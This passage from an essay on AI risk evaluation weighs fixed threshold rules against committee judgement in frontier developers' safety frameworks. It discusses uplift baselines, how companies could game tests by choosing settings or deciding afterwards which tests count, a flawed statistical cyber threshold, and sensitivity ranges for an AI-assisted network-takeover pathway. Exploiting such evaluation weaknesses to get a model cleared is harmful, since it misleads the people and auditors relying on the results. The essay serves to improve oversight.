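The same decision also shows the weakness of relying on judgement. OpenAI described o3 and GPT-5 with the same phrase but treated them differently, and nobody outside the company could have predicted this from the published scores. The change was towards caution in this case, but without a rule, a committee can also loosen its standard, perhaps when a competitor is about to release a model. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that when outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify the pace of release it wants while claiming to be as careful as its rivals.

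Better rules can address some of the problems cited as reasons to rely on judgement. OpenAI, for example, worries about small gains that add up. If each new model multiplies a novice's chances of success by 1.2, a rule that compares it only with the previous model will never detect a doubling, even though four models together multiply those chances by 2.07. A rule with a fixed baseline will detect it, and OpenAI's framework already uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A developer can also commit in advance to discarding and repeating any test during which the software changes, and can set a lower threshold to account for some errors being worse than others.

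Holistic judgement can be gamed too. Under a fixed rule, a company that wants to clear a model can choose favourable test settings. Under holistic judgement, it can also decide after testing which tests matter. Others can at least try to reproduce a number that came from favourable settings.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, but it applies mainly to publishing details. A developer could give its stages, questions and rules to an outside auditor before testing and publish only the fact that it had done so. The auditor could then check, without revealing anything to attackers, whether the developer had followed its rules.

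The risk-modelling method of Murray and colleagues shows where the rules would come in. As Anterola and colleagues summarize it, evaluators

1. define the risk scenarios,
2. build a model of each one,
3. estimate the risk without AI,
4. choose indicators, such as test scores, that stand in for AI ability,
5. estimate the uplift from AI, and
6. combine the results into an overall estimate.

Evaluators following these steps would choose the division into stages in step 2, before any model's scores could influence it. Step 4 requires an indicator to be unsaturated, confirmed by independent researchers, and directly relevant to the risk. OpenAI's five-stage questions are saturated, as OpenAI recognised in February 2025. The tacit-knowledge test is hard to confirm independently because its questions are secret. This trade-off is hard to avoid, since publishing a test lets others confirm it but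 also lets models find the answers.

Anterola and colleagues propose a precise cyber threshold, a completion rate distinguishable from zero, but it doesn't work as intended. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of plausible success rates, to be above zero. But one success is always enough to meet that requirement, however many attempts there were. They could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed a small rate, such as 5%. With ten attempts, a model would then need three successes, so Mythos Preview would cross the threshold with its six and GPT-5.5 would not with its two. Because they published the rule, anyone can find the mistake and suggest a correction, which would be much harder if a committee had made a similar mistake in private.

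A developer could combine the two approaches by fixing a rule in advance and treating it as a minimum. Its committee could always be more cautious than the rule, but would have to publish its reasons for being less cautious. OpenAI could still have treated ChatGPT agent as High under this arrangement, while a company that wanted to clear a model despite a bad result would have to explain why the test was misleading. The committee could still respond to faulty tests and new evidence, but overriding the rule to clear a model would require more justification than overriding it to restrict one, because wrongly clearing a model could do more harm.

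### Reporting a range

Rules would be more useful if developers also reported how much the result could change under other reasonable choices. Anterola and colleagues do this for their eight-phase network takeover, which has a success rate of 0.084. They took the phase probabilities from a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which AI helps most with getting into the network and running the first malicious code. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, the hard parts are moving between machines and getting data out, so the two attacks can have different bottlenecks even if they share a list of phases.

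Anterola and colleagues kept six of the eight phases fixed and varied the chance of moving between machines from 0.50 to 0.80 and the chance of getting data out from 0.70 to 0.95. The success rate for the whole pathway then ranged from about 0.05 to about 0.12. If a policy's threshold were 0.10, the model could fall on either side of it, depending on two probabilities that nobody has measured for this attack. The uncertainty about those two phases wouldn't affect the verdict at a threshold of 0.02 or 0.20.

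This range comes from uncertainty about the probabilities, and the phases stay the same. It is still relevant to the choice of stages, because a coarser division could have hidden the problem. If the borrowed model had combined all the work inside the network into one phase with a single probability, readers could not have seen that two parts of it came from the wrong kind of attack.

The range also leaves out a larger uncertainty about which success rate to use. Anterola and colleagues base the harm they attribute to this pathway on the rate at which models finish the simulation, which for Mythos Preview is 0.60, seven times the product of the phase probabilities. The two figures measure different things, since the simulation has no active defenders and the borrowed probabilities concern real businesses. But choosing between them would change a verdict much more than adjusting the two doubtful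 phases.

Reporting ranges doesn't always weaken a conclusion. Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI with Mythos Preview's abilities could add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year if anyone could use it, with about 73% coming from common crimes such as phishing. Their estimate ignores defenders' use of AI. If defenders could prevent three quarters of the harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion, still far above the $1 billion they use as a reference. Their conclusion about restricted access for vetted users is less secure because, as they acknowledge, it depends on the estimate of total cybercrime losses and on how well the vetting works.

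Developers could present the biological results in a system card in the same way. The STREAM reporting standard already calls for them to state the smallest effect their trials could have detected. They could add the verdict under two or three plausible divisions of the pathway, the weights they used, and the smallest change in any stage score that would have reversed the verdict. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could have reported whether the verdict would have been the same without SecureBio's ten questions, or with o3's original score on ProtocolQA. It could have done all of this without publishing any of its test questions.
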